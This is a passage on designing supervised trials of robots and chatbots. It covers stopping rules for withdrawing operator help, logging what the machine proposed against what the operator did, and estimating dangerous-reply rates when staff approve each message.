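Rules that the researchers set in advance are safer. For example, they might approve each of a chatbot's replies until it has gone 300 consecutive conversations without proposing anything dangerous. If the conversations are independent, this puts the 95% upper limit for the rate of dangerous proposals at about 1%. The count needs no correction for harms that the operator prevented, because it includes proposals that never reached a user.

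The trial also needs a rule for restoring help. Suppose a robot goes back to the previous stage if at least two of its first 50 sessions contain a serious fault. If the true fault rate is 1%, the chance that it will be sent back needlessly is about 9%. If the true rate is 5%, the chance that it will be sent back is about 72%. For a fault that could kill someone, a single case should be enough to send the robot back.

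Users may improve with practice while the operator's help is being withdrawn, which would make the machine look better than it is. In a trial with several schools or clinics, researchers can randomize when each one moves to the next stage. Sites that have not yet moved still have the old level of help and can serve as a comparison.

### Log every intervention and what the machine would have done

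The log should contain the action the machine proposed, the information it had, and what the operator did instead, when and why. The operator should separately record any help given outside the control panel, such as a spoken hint. With these details, researchers can answer several of Riek's reporting questions and count how often the machine would have acted differently.

Researchers have to choose whether the operator sees the machine's proposals. At the library, the operators decided without seeing the software's interpretation, which made it easier to compare the two independently. Senft's supervisor saw every suggestion, which made teaching possible but may have influenced her choices.

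A supervisor may reject a suggestion even when it is good. The numbers of suggestions that Senft's supervisor accepted and rejected stayed roughly constant over the 25 sessions, although the researchers had expected rejections to fall. After the third session, she wrote in her diary that she was cancelling everything to avoid inappropriate suggestions. By the thirteenth, she had noticed that the robot was "often suggesting good things" that she was skipping automatically. She found the work easier with practice, but the robot made suggestions so often that she did not always have time to judge them. Independent raters who do not know which actions came from the machine can assess a sample of them more fairly.

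Even a complete log cannot show how users would have reacted to actions the machine proposed but never carried out. If the machine agrees with the operator on 90% of turns, and the turns are independent, it would have produced only about 35% of ten-turn conversations exactly as they happened (0.9¹⁰). In the rest, everything after the first disagreement follows from what the operator said instead. The machine's next proposal may look good only because the operator has just repaired the conversation.

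Researchers can measure users' immediate reactions to the machine's real mistakes by letting its own action go ahead at randomly chosen moments, unless the operator considers it harmful. They can then compare what users do next with what they do after the operator's choice, counting any blocked action as a failure of the machine. To find out how mistakes build up over a whole session, they still need a trial arm in which the machine runs without the operator.

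### When nobody can go unsupervised

Some trials cannot have an autonomous arm because the risk to participants is too great, as with a chatbot for people who may be suicidal. Researchers can then claim only that the supervised system works, and should state how many supervisors it needs, how quickly they respond and how often they step in.

Researchers can still learn something about the machine's own safety if staff approve each reply before delivery. Suppose the chatbot proposes a dangerous reply in four of 2,000 independent conversations and staff block all four. The researchers can report a rate of 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.5%. This rate measures the machine, but only in conversations that staff kept on a safe course, with people who may have known that staff were reading.

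Researchers can use simulated users to test whether one bad reply leads to worse ones when nobody corrects the chatbot. They can also withdraw supervision from harmless functions, such as scheduling a session, while keeping it for replies about self-harm. A clinic could then rely on the machine alone for scheduling, but would still need staff with enough time to check the other replies before they go out.
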